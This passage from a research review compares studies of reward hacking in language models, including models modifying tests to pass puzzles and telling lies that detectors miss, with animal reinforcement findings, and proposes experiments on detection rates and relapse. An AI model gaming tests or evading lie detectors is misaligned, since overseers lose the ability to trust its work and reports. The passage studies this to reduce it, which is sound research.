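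However, when Khalifa and colleagues told their model not to modify the tests, it cheated less but also solved fewer puzzles. With stricter wording, it stopped solving puzzles altogether. Removing the cheating examples before reinforcement learning worked best, keeping cheating near zero and producing the highest rate of honest solutions. This requires the developer to check every example reliably, but only once.

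Training can also reduce reward hacking without a detector. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* limited drift only in how the model processed the task description and left its answers free to change. Hacking stayed under 3 percent on three tasks, while standard training produced rates of up to 100 percent. Accuracy on the real task was as good or better. This fits Cundy and Gleave's finding that limiting drift can matter as much as detection, although they limited drift in the answers.

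### Which animal experiments have a counterpart?

Cundy and Gleave came closest to varying the detection rate alone, since false alarms did not penalize truthful answers in their main experiment. But making the detector less strict also changed which lies it missed, so the misses were not random. Ward and colleagues lowered the detection rate for the detectable hacks in their six simple tasks to 50, 25 and 10 percent, although each task also had another kind of hack that could never be detected.

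An experiment closer to a variable-ratio schedule would penalize a random share of hacks and no honest work. Wong and colleagues' programming task would suit it. With their rewards and a model that solves 35 percent of the problems, hacks and honest attempts would earn the same average reward if 65 percent of hacks were detected. If only average reward matters, hacking should take over below that detection rate and disappear above it. Different results would suggest that the history or pattern of penalties also matters.

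These studies scored each answer as a whole, and none delayed the penalty. Delay matters more for systems that work through long tasks, where a developer may find a hack many steps later or after the task is over.

None of them tested for relapse either, by ending the penalties and continuing to train. Hacking could return if the loophole still earns reward, as suppressed behavior often does in animals, and how fast it returned might depend on whether the earlier penalties had been constant or occasional. Khalifa and colleagues found a hint that training history matters. Six of their eight models did not learn to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. After imitating solutions, only 1.2 percent of which cheated, most of the six still almost never cheated at first, but several learned to within about 100 updates. Penalized models might keep a similar trace of their original behavior,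 though this experiment did not test that.

The models that received penalties had at most about 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest commercial systems. Cundy and Gleave compared models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and found no clear trend with size. Larger models might find undetected hacks sooner, but lie detectors were also slightly more accurate on larger models. The researchers also built an incentive to cheat into each task, for instance by rewarding an undetected lie twice as much as the truth. Wong and colleagues trained for at most 800 updates, too few to show whether a suppressed hack would eventually return.
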